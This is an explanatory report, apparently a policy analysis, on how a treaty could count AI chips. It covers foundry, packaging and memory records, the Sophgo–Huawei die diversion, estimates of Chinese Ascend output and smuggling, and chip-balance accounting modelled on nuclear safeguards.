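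Cankaya sees TSMC as a source that would let Washington and Beijing avoid relying on each other for data. China might disagree, because TSMC complies with American export rules and is based in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Publishing the root would help detect later tampering, but China would probably still want its own inspectors to see how TSMC compiled the record.

### The Sophgo dies

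TSMC's dealings with the Chinese chip designer Sophgo show how little a foundry may know about its customers. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, had found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020.

TSMC alerted the US government and suspended shipments to Sophgo, which had ordered dies matching the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

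Estimates of how many of the dies TSMC made differ considerably. In March 2025, Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote that government officials had told him the number was more than two million. The following month, Reuters quoted the RAND researcher Lennart Heim's estimate of nearly three million. TSMC should be able to give the exact number from its order records, which is one advantage of factory data over outside estimates.

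Those records did not prevent the diversion. TSMC had the design, counted the wafers and knew that Sophgo was paying, yet it produced a very large number of dies that apparently went to a company it had stopped supplying four years earlier. Its order records could have been completely accurate without identifying the final user. TechInsights found the connection by examining a finished product, and production data cannot replace that kind of evidence.

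A record of chip IDs would have helped with the investigation more than with prevention. Anyone who obtained a Huawei processor could have opened it, read the die's ID and asked TSMC to match it to an order, but by then Huawei already had the dies.

The US government responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to presume that a logic chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process was a restricted AI chip unless they had specified grounds to conclude otherwise. For example, the chip's designer might be on an approved list, or a trusted packaging company might confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has about 80 billion). The rule gave packaging companies part of the job of checking what a foundry's customer was really making.

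### Packaging plants

A packaging plant receives logic dies and memory stacks and records how many complete units pass its final tests. This count is closer than any other upstream company's to the number of usable AI chips. A foundry's die count doesn't show how many dies went into each chip or how many are still in storage. The packaging plant can determine the first number, and it can also count the units that fail during assembly.

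A packaging plant can also tell a good deal about each chip's capability. The number of dies and memory stacks in a package, together with the customer's specification, would usually identify the chip model. If the plant recorded each die's ID, a verifier could match its finished chips to the foundry's wafers.

TSMC does much of the packaging for leading AI chips, so its records may cover both fabrication and packaging. But a designer can also have its dies packaged elsewhere, such as by ASE in Taiwan or the American company Amkor. A treaty body would need records from all of these companies to compare the dies that left TSMC with those that packaging plants received. Any difference would be dies in storage, in transit or in unknown hands.

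That comparison could have raised questions about the Sophgo dies. If none of the participating plants had received them, TSMC's records would have shown a growing number of dies delivered to Sophgo with no matching finished chips. The comparison would not have worked if Sophgo had reported a legitimate packaging plant in China that inspectors could not visit.

The packaging plant's knowledge ends when it ships the finished chips to the designer, a server assembler or a distributor.

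### Memory makers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks they have made, which generation each belongs to and who bought it. Inspectors can use these sales to check the chip count without relying on TSMC. A packaging plant that reported 100,000 H100s, for example, should have used about 500,000 working stacks, because each H100 has five.

The calculation is less certain in the other direction. The same 500,000 stacks could supply about 62,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which use eight each. A memory maker may know which product a buyer plans to use the stacks in, but it cannot confirm this from its own production line. Some stacks will also fail during packaging, and buyers may hold others in reserve for months.

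Memory records are most useful for detecting inconsistencies. Suppose a chip designer bought enough memory stacks for 300,000 chips, but its packaging plants reported only 200,000. The extra stacks could be in a warehouse, or the designer could be using an undeclared plant. The memory makers could not tell which, but inspectors would know whom to ask.

A chipmaker with its own source of memory could avoid this check. Brown says China can import DUV machines capable of making HBM2E and perhaps some HBM3, the next generation. If CXMT or another Chinese company supplied Huawei with memory stacks, those stacks would not appear in the files of the three main memory makers.

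### Factories inside China

SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers keep the same kinds of records as TSMC, including wafer starts, yields and customers, but foreign governments have no agreed right to inspect them. The best outside evidence comes from equipment makers, along with satellite images, public accounts, intelligence and laboratories that examine finished chips.

Equipment deliveries can establish an upper limit on chip production. Brown and his colleagues tried to calculate how much China could make with its current lithography machines, assuming that Chinese firms would master other important production steps, such as etching. They estimate that even if every suitable machine were used only for AI chips, China would produce roughly a tenth as many as the United States through 2035. The result depends on the machines' speed and on an estimated stock of equipment, so it provides little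 information about how many AI chips Chinese plants make now.

To estimate how many AI chips SMIC makes, an observer would also need to know what share of its advanced capacity goes to them and what share of its dies work. Both figures are uncertain. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk puts China's stock of domestically designed AI chips at around one million H100-equivalents (H100e), compared with more than 30 million in the United States, but warns that "everyone's numbers are hazy."

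Laboratory examination can identify a chip's maker and manufacturing process, but a few samples cannot show how many chips were made. The Sophgo case shows how easily an outsider could attribute chips to the wrong factory. Before the discovery, someone counting Ascend 910B processors might reasonably have assumed that SMIC made all the dies, which would have led them to overestimate Chinese production and miss a large number of dies from Taiwan.

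Foreign equipment makers will probably see less over time, with or without the MATCH Act. Brown expects Chinese suppliers to replace imported etching and deposition machines before they can replace lithography tools. He does not expect China to make enough good DUV machines for a major expansion of AI chip production until the 2030s. Until then, treaty inspectors could compare China's own factory declarations with the records of ASML and other foreign suppliers. Once Chinese plants rely mainly on domestic equipment, inspectors would need regular access to the plants.

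## Counting AI chips from factory data

Wafer starts, die tests, memory sales and packaging logs each count a different object. A treaty that limits AI chips needs all of them converted to finished chips. The conversion takes only multiplication and division, but chipmakers publish few of the numbers involved, so outsiders must estimate most of them.

### From wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI publishes the formulas it uses to work out how many wafers and how much memory a given number of chips consumed. Run in reverse, they give the largest number of finished chips that each input allows:

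- Logic: wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield
- Packaging: packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- Memory: gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ÷ gigabytes per chip × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of assembled units that work. It appears in every line because a failed assembly usually ruins the dies and memory already attached. Each chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be made.

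Take Nvidia's B300, its best-selling AI chip at the end of 2025, which has two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Each die is close in size to the H100's, so a wafer holds about 60. Epoch AI puts die yields for advanced chips at 50 to 85 percent, falling as dies get larger. It assumes that 95 to 99 percent of assemblies succeed with the older version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer with the newer version that the B300 uses. Suppose, then, that 70 percent of dies and 90 percent of assemblies work:

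1. 1,000 wafers give about 42,000 working dies.
2. With two dies to a chip, they make 21,000 pairs.
3. After packaging losses, 18,900 finished B300s remain.

At a die yield of 50 percent the same wafers would produce 13,500 chips, and at 85 percent almost 23,000.

The 21,000 pairs also need about 6 million gigabytes of memory. If the memory makers delivered only 4.5 million, the packaging plant could start about 15,600 units and finish 14,000, while more than 10,000 good dies stayed in storage. Packaging all 21,000 pairs would also take about 1,400 packaging wafers, if 15 packages this large fit on each.

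Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200, a related chip with two dies and 192 gigabytes of memory, offers a rough check on these assumptions. It puts the cost of making the chip between $5,700 and $7,300. With a logic wafer at $17,500, a packaging wafer at $17,000, memory at $15 a gigabyte and $600 for other parts, the assumptions above give just under $6,000. One assumption could be far off only if another were off in the opposite direction.

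### Why packaging and memory are better guides than wafers

AI chips use most of the world's supply of some inputs and a small share of others. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90 percent of its HBM by value. They used about 12 percent of advanced logic output, meaning wafers in the 3 nm and 5 nm generations. A more detailed Epoch AI calculation gives shares of about 87 percent for CoWoS, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic.

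The gap exists because phones and computers also need advanced logic. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers together. HBM and CoWoS, by contrast, have few large customers outside AI.

AI chips' small share of advanced logic wafers greatly affects any attempt to count them from wafer starts. Epoch AI estimates world production of advanced wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each chip generation by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up on the assumption that TSMC has 90 percent of the market. Its figures for the four quarters of 2025 total about 3.83 million wafers, so 1 percent is about 38,000.

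At 60 dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield, those 38,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million working dies. That is enough for roughly 1.5 million single-die chips like the H100, or 720,000 two-die chips like the B300. Across Epoch AI's range of yields, the total runs from about half a million to nearly two million chips.

A foundry could move one advanced wafer in a hundred from phone processors to AI dies without changing its total wafer starts. A treaty body that monitored only the total would not detect the change. It would need a breakdown of starts by chip design, or data from later in the production line.

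The table repeats the calculation for CoWoS packaging and HBM. The CoWoS total is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 377,000 packaging wafers, about 59 percent of supply, and the HBM total is based on a market worth $35 billion.

| Input | 1 percent of 2025 supply | B300s this could support |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | about 38,000 wafers | about 720,000 |
| CoWoS packaging | about 6,400 wafers | about 86,000 |
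| HBM | about $350 million | about 73,000 |

An error of one percentage point in a packaging or memory count hides about a tenth as many chips as the same error in a wafer count. Packaging plants and memory makers are also harder to bypass, because spare logic dies are useless for AI without packaging and memory. A few companies, such as Groq, have designed AI chips that store data in memory on the logic die, and a memory count would miss those.

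Epoch AI estimates that the four designers it tracks used 99 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but their share fell to 84 percent by the fourth as TSMC expanded quickly. Over the whole year, about 13 percent of capacity was not attributed to any of the four. That is some 83,000 packaging wafers, enough for more than a million B300 chips. Epoch AI warns against treating this remainder as spare capacity, because it also includes other designers' chips, suppliers' stock and estimation errors.

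Even so, the remainder can reveal real purchases. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, did not match the four designers' needs. The share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter, after US restrictions on selling HBM to China took effect. Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling it before then. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone exported about seven million stacks to China in December 2024, which wafer data would not have shown.

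### How far off outside estimates can be

Every figure in the last few paragraphs is an outsider's estimate. The wafer count depends heavily on the price of a wafer, which TSMC does not publish and which varies by customer. Epoch AI assumes a price of $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer, with a middle value of $20,000. Its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments exceed SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent. Over the year the two differ by about 93,000 wafers, which could hold almost four million working dies the size of an H100's. TSMC's market share is also uncertain. If it were 85 percent instead of 90, the world total would rise from 3.83 million wafers to more than four million.

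Packaging capacity is also uncertain, because TSMC does not disclose it. Analysts put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the difference is enough for about 135,000 B300s a month. Analysts also disagree about who used the capacity. Epoch AI attributes 81,000 packaging wafers to Google's chips in 2025, while JP Morgan attributes 96,000 to Broadcom, which handles production of Google's chips. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta.

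Timing causes a different kind of error. Parts go into a chip weeks before anyone sells it, so an analyst who starts from sales has to guess when each part was used. Epoch AI's detailed calculation uses these lags before sale:

| Input | Lag assumed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10 weeks | 8 to 14 weeks |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |

For logic, Epoch AI's FAQ gives a lag of 12 weeks, while its earlier analysis used 16. With a 16-week lag, the chips of 2025 came from wafers finished between about September 2024 and August 2025. Those wafers numbered 3.2 to 3.5 million, well below the total for the calendar year.

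These weeks matter because the industry is growing so fast. Spending on AI chip components rose 5.4-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, or about 27 percent a quarter. If chip output grew at the same pace, an analyst who misdated production by ten weeks would misjudge its level by about a fifth. Timing errors affect annual totals less, and Epoch AI trusts those totals more than its quarterly figures.

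Finished chips can also sit unsold in a warehouse, so sales figures do not include them. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once Washington allowed the sales. This stock would have filled 140 clusters of 5,000 chips, and each chip has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia finished 15 percent of the stock in the first quarter of 2025. If so, more than 100,000 chips had been in storage for at least nine months.

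Nvidia's accounts give the value of its inventory in dollars but not the number of chips. In January 2026 it reported $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished goods, all recorded at manufacturing cost. To get a chip count, Epoch AI estimates how much of this value is AI chips and divides that by the cost of making one. Given its range of cost estimates for the B200, $1 billion of finished B200s could be 137,000 to 175,000 chips.

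A write-down sometimes gives a better clue to the number of chips. In April 2025, US restrictions blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock as a result. Epoch AI estimated that this stock amounted to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched other reports of the number left unsold.

Companies occasionally disclose their totals, which gives the best test of an outside estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwell chips through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its combined total was only about 2 percent too low, but its Blackwell figure was 15 percent too low, a gap of 460,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips at the time.

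Amazon's chips were much harder to estimate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated total deliveries of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million, relying partly on satellite images of data centers. In February Amazon said it had received 1.4 million. Epoch AI revised its figure and published the earlier one alongside it. Epoch AI is a careful team, but its first estimate was 1.1 million chips too high. A state that wanted to hide its chips would leave fewer clues than Amazon, which has commercial reasons to advertise its success.

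Analysts' estimates often agree more closely than this. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's packaging use in 2024, 187,000 wafers, is within 3 percent of JP Morgan's. Such agreement is encouraging, but analysts read many of the same industry reports, so if they share a wrong assumption, they would reach the same wrong answer.

### What factory records would settle

An inspector with the records of the foundry, the packaging plants and the memory makers could avoid most of this guesswork. The inspector would not need wafer prices, and could use recorded yields and dated production lots instead of assumed yields and lags. They could also count inventory in the warehouse instead of estimating it from a balance sheet. The 4 to 13 percent gap between two estimates of TSMC's wafers would shrink to the size of any clerical errors in the company's records.

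Inspectors' main problem would be dishonest records, and scrap counts are the obvious ones to falsify. If a plant assembled a million B300s and 90 percent worked, it could hide 20,000 working chips as scrap by reporting that only 88 percent did. Inspectors might believe the lower figure, because yields for this kind of packaging started low and improved through 2025, so a bad month could be genuine.

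A foundry could hide dies in the same way. The four designers used roughly 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025, about a tenth of the total. If every wafer carried 60 large dies, understating the yield by one percentage point would leave 230,000 dies unrecorded, enough for about 100,000 B300s after packaging losses.

Inspectors could make it harder to pass off working chips as scrap by counting failed parts too. They could ask plants to keep rejected dies and packages until someone has checked a sample and watched the rest being destroyed. Memory records would also help, because another company makes the memory. Each B300 has eight memory stacks, so a plant that falsely reported scrapping 20,000 B300s would also have to account for 160,000 stacks. The plant could claim the stacks were destroyed in the failed assemblies, but it would then have to show the remains.

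With records from cooperative companies, inspectors could reduce the error in a count from hundreds of thousands of chips to a level that depends mostly on how well they can check scrap and stock. This is realistic for American chip designs, which are produced mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but much less so in China.

### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei's Ascend 910 series is the leading Chinese family of AI chips. The 910B has one main logic die, and the newer 910C combines two. Most analysts put 2024 output of the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated 910C output at about 50,000.

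The estimates for 2025 vary more. Epoch AI collected figures from SemiAnalysis, the broker Bernstein, Bloomberg's reporting and the US Commerce Department, and then chose its own best estimate.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
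| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's estimates of the number of Ascend chips differ by only 15 percent. But the 910C needs two dies, so SemiAnalysis's mix of models implies about 1.46 million dies and Bernstein's about 1.05 million, a difference of almost 40 percent. A treaty body that inferred Chinese wafer production from the number of Ascends would get quite different answers depending on which estimate it used.

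The Commerce Department's figure is a quarter of the highest one, and Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supports that reading. It says that Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascends in 2025 but made most of them from TSMC wafers it had imported before sanctions took effect. If so, both figures may be roughly right, with the high one counting chips sold and the low one counting what Chinese plants could produce alone.

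The stockpile would also mean that many Ascend chips were finished more than a year after their wafers were made, whereas Epoch AI assumes a lag of weeks for Nvidia. A verifier who dated those wafers by when the chips were sold would wrongly attribute wafers made earlier in Taiwan to Chinese factories.

Memory supply provides a partial check on these estimates. The 910B carries four HBM stacks, and a 910C with two such dies would need eight, so the 2025 output that SemiAnalysis estimates would use about 5.8 million stacks. The seven million that Samsung reportedly shipped to China in December 2024 would cover all of them. Memory supply therefore doesn't rule out the highest estimate, even without Chinese-made HBM. Stockpiled memory can also delay the effect of a supply cut by a year or more. Chinese memory makers are also catching up. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter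 GPUs?* (2026) reports that they already produce HBM2 and have announced HBM3 for 2026.

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of 2025's Ascend chips at about 530,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow because Epoch largely assumes that SemiAnalysis's estimate is right. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would come to no more than about 155,000 H100e, even if all of them were 910Cs.

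A listed company can provide firmer numbers. Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer whose chips SMIC manufactures, reported in its annual report that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. These totals include cheap chips for small devices, so Epoch AI used revenue to separate the products and estimated that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Each is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, so they add roughly 29,000 H100e.

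By all these estimates, China makes a small share of the world's AI chips. The designers that Epoch AI tracks sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, so Huawei's share was about 5 percent at most. An estimate cited in the paper on Nvidia's chips puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, with a projected fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's. Their figure may be lower because they leave out chips made from Taiwanese wafers.

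Future output depends on yield, which is the least certain number. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* examined a phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and concluded that the process would not be viable for AI chips because their much larger dies would have low yields.

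Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. If 75 of these dies fit on a wafer, SMIC would need about 107,000 wafers at a 20 percent yield, 53,000 at 40 percent and 27,000 at 80 percent. An observer who learned from a spy or a satellite that SMIC had processed 53,000 wafers for Huawei could not tell, without knowing the yield, whether they held 800,000 good dies or 3.2 million.

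### A ceiling from lithography machines

Because yields and orders are secret, Nick Brown estimates a ceiling on China's AI chip output from its chipmaking machines. He told ChinaTalk that the ceiling is about a tenth of American output through 2035. He assumes, in China's favor, that Chinese firms learn to make their own etching and deposition equipment and use every immersion lithography machine only for AI chips.

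Generous assumptions about China's output make the estimate more reliable as an upper limit. If China cannot match US output even by making only AI chips, it cannot do so while also making other products, provided that the machine count and speeds are correct and China gets no more machines.

Fedasiuk and Torres show how the arithmetic of such a bound works, using only the 90 or so immersion machines that they estimate China bought in 2024:

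1. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour without ever stopping completes about 2.4 million exposures, or passes, a year.
2. A modern 7 nm chip has more than 80 lithography steps. For the dozen or so most critical layers, the older machines have to make two to four passes instead of one.
3. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafer starts a year at the 7 nm level.

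The third step's estimate is a little high. Ninety machines make 216 million passes a year. If each wafer takes 80 steps, 12 of which need four passes and the rest one, it needs 116 passes, so the machines can process fewer than two million wafers a year. Maintenance stops would reduce that further. But a plant can print the less demanding layers on older equipment, which would free up the immersion machines.

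With only 20 working dies on each wafer, two million wafers would yield 40 million dies, about 25 times the 1.6 million Huawei planned. This upper bound can rule out very high claims, but it is useless as an estimate of actual production. China's immersion machines also make memory and chips for cars and consumer electronics, and yields, memory and packaging would limit AI chip output well before lithography did.

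The two ceilings are hard to reconcile. Forty million dies would make about 20 million 910Cs, equivalent to about 15 million H100e. That is more than the tracked designers sold in 2025, and it would come from about a quarter of the machines in China. Brown estimates that all of the machines together could produce a tenth of American output. American production should grow a great deal by 2035, which explains part of the difference. The rest must come from how many working chips each calculation expects from a machine. Brown says the number of machines makes the American advantage he calculates "essentially guaranteed," but negotiators would want to see the assumed passes, operating hours and yields before relying on that claim.

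They would also want to check the count of machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, the report behind Brown's estimate finds that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, 270 of them the NXT:1980i model. Tom's Hardware considers the total plausible but questions some of the other estimates.

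ASML's published accounts cannot confirm Brown's annual import figures, but they show that it sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025. If Brown's figures are right, China took 70 percent of them in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on sales to China by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, used more detailed data from toolmakers that distinguished restricted Chinese buyers from others. It found that ASML sold a majority of its immersion machines to China in 2024.

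The count of 343 excludes some machines that could matter, namely those delivered to foreign-owned plants in China and those from other makers. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 percent. The count may also include machines that no longer work, and no outsider knows how many are still running. The machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work.

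A machine's speed can also change after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes upgrades that improve the accuracy and throughput of older machines, restoring some of Chinese plants' capacity to make advanced chips. An upper limit on chip output calculated from the original specifications would then be too low.

The stock of machines will probably grow. If China kept importing about 90 a year, its stock would double in less than four years, and Brown thinks near parity with the United States could follow within a decade if American production also slowed. His low ceiling therefore depends on governments stopping further sales, as the MATCH Act proposes.

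Chinese-built lithography machines would raise the limit on China's chip output even if imports of foreign machines stopped. The bank UBS forecasts that China could mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The first Chinese models will add little capacity. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that they trail ASML's in performance and reliability and depend on critical parts from abroad, mostly from Japan.

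As long as Chinese builders need the parts, a treaty body could count those too, because the Japanese suppliers know how many they have sold. After that, it could update its ceiling only with figures that China declared or that inspectors collected inside Chinese factories.

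## Accounting for chips after they leave the factory

Even a perfect factory count would not show whether anyone was hiding chips. To find that out, a verifier would have to compare the number of chips that should exist with the number inspectors can find. The simplest way is to draw up a balance for each country:

unaccounted chips = initial stock + production + imports − exports − verified holdings − verified scrap

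The initial stock is the number of chips in the country on the day the treaty starts. Verified holdings are the chips that inspectors have confirmed in data centers and warehouses. Verified scrap is the broken chips whose remains inspectors have seen. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, except for chips in transit.

A result of zero means inspectors have found every chip that should exist, and a positive result means some are missing. A negative result means they have found more chips than the records allow, so at least one record is wrong.

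### How errors add up

Each term has its own error, which carries into the final figure. The table shows a hypothetical country five years into a treaty.

| Term | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stock | 3,000,000 | 300,000 (10 percent) |
| Production | 500,000 | 25,000 (5 percent) |
| Imports | 1,000,000 | 20,000 (2 percent) |
| Exports | 200,000 | 4,000 (2 percent) |
| Verified holdings | 4,100,000 | 41,000 (1 percent) |
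| Verified scrap | 150,000 | 15,000 (10 percent) |

The balance leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 5,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is about 305,000 chips, six times the number missing, so the country could be hiding anywhere from zero to about 350,000 chips.

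Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the error in the initial stock. If inspectors halved all the other errors, the combined error would fall only from 305,000 to 301,000. If they instead reduced the error in the initial stock to 1 percent, the combined error would fall to 62,000.

Squaring the errors before adding them is appropriate for honest mistakes. But a government that wanted to hide chips would understate its stock and production and overstate its scrap. These errors all lower the number of chips it appears to have, so they add up in full, to 405,000 chips.

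Holdings are the easiest term to check, because inspectors can sample them. Suppose the country declared 4.1 million chips but 5,000 of them did not exist. Inspectors who asked to see about 2,500 chips chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. They would need to read each chip's ID, so that the operator could not show them the same chip at two sites.

The main alternative to inspecting chips in person is to check their location remotely. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check for enforcing US export controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said that only two currently meet their standards: physical inspections and timing signals between the chip and trusted servers. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios,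 inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. He added that the signal method has serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up.

### Chips made before the treaty

Inspectors can watch new chips leave a packaging plant, but they have to reconstruct the initial stock from old sales records. A chip sold in 2021 may have passed through a distributor, changed owners twice and failed in 2024 before anyone had a reason to track it.

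ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100s, the H100's predecessor, before US controls took effect in October 2022. If a quarter of these had failed and been scrapped before a treaty began, China would be about 49,000 chips short, with no remains to prove they had failed. Inspectors could not tell whether this explanation was true. The missing chips would equal about 15,600 H100-equivalents (H100e), or roughly three clusters of 5,000 H100s.

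A published fingerprint of TSMC's chip IDs could establish how many old chips the company made, but not how many still work.

Chips made before a treaty will matter less over time if chip production keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100e, and the chip designers that Epoch tracks sold more than 10 million of those in 2025. At that pace, pre-treaty chips would soon be a small part of the total. But a treaty that limited chip production would slow this down, so the stricter the limit, the longer the old chips would matter.

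### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts of this kind for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors then measure the material and compare it with the declared accounts. The difference between the declared and measured amounts is called material unaccounted for.

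Some difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is normal, because material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect. The IAEA therefore compares the difference with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A difference well below that amount is tolerable, but one several times larger could conceal the loss of enough material for a weapon.

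A chip treaty would need its own significant quantity. Nobody has agreed on one, but the 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart use for a hidden cluster could be a starting point. The combined error in the invented country above was 61 times that number. Each year, better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips that matters, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

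Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Chips give off no such signal once they are switched off.

Nuclear accounts can also be incomplete. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. The IAEA now investigates suspicious sites much more often, partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. According to Baker, the strongest version of the system has had no known major failures.

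### Smuggled chips in China

China offers the best real-world test of a chip balance, because several groups have estimated how many chips reached China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time.

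Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of smuggling in indictments and press investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e.

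Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. One is an indictment of employees of the American server maker Supermicro. The other is a gap in the chip balance of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 (about 111,000 H100e) are unaccounted for, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

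The share of smuggling that investigators have detected matters even more. Epoch AI's median assumption is 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. Feldgoise compares the undetected share to the underwater part of an iceberg, where it makes a big difference whether that part is 50 or 90 percent. If 50 percent of smuggling were undetected, the 282,000 H100e in the allegations would imply a total of 564,000, and if 90 percent were undetected, the total would be 2.8 million.

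Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds chips that buyers obtained without sellers. The number of sellers and the volume each handles are both very uncertain. For 2025, the estimated number of sellers ranges from 20 to 200, and a typical seller might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

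The two medians are fairly close, but the methods share some evidence. Both use press reports, and Epoch AI lists several cases under both headings.

This market method builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS reached this estimate by simulating many combinations of supply routes and order sizes, based on reported cases. It also found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips, whose stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable."

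ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The Supermicro indictment led it to raise its median for that year by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

The CNAS figure counts chips, while Epoch AI's headline figure counts H100e. Epoch AI converted all three estimates into both units, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
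| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

In 2024 the average smuggled chip had slightly less computing power than an H100, because some were older A100s. In 2025 many were Blackwell chips, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

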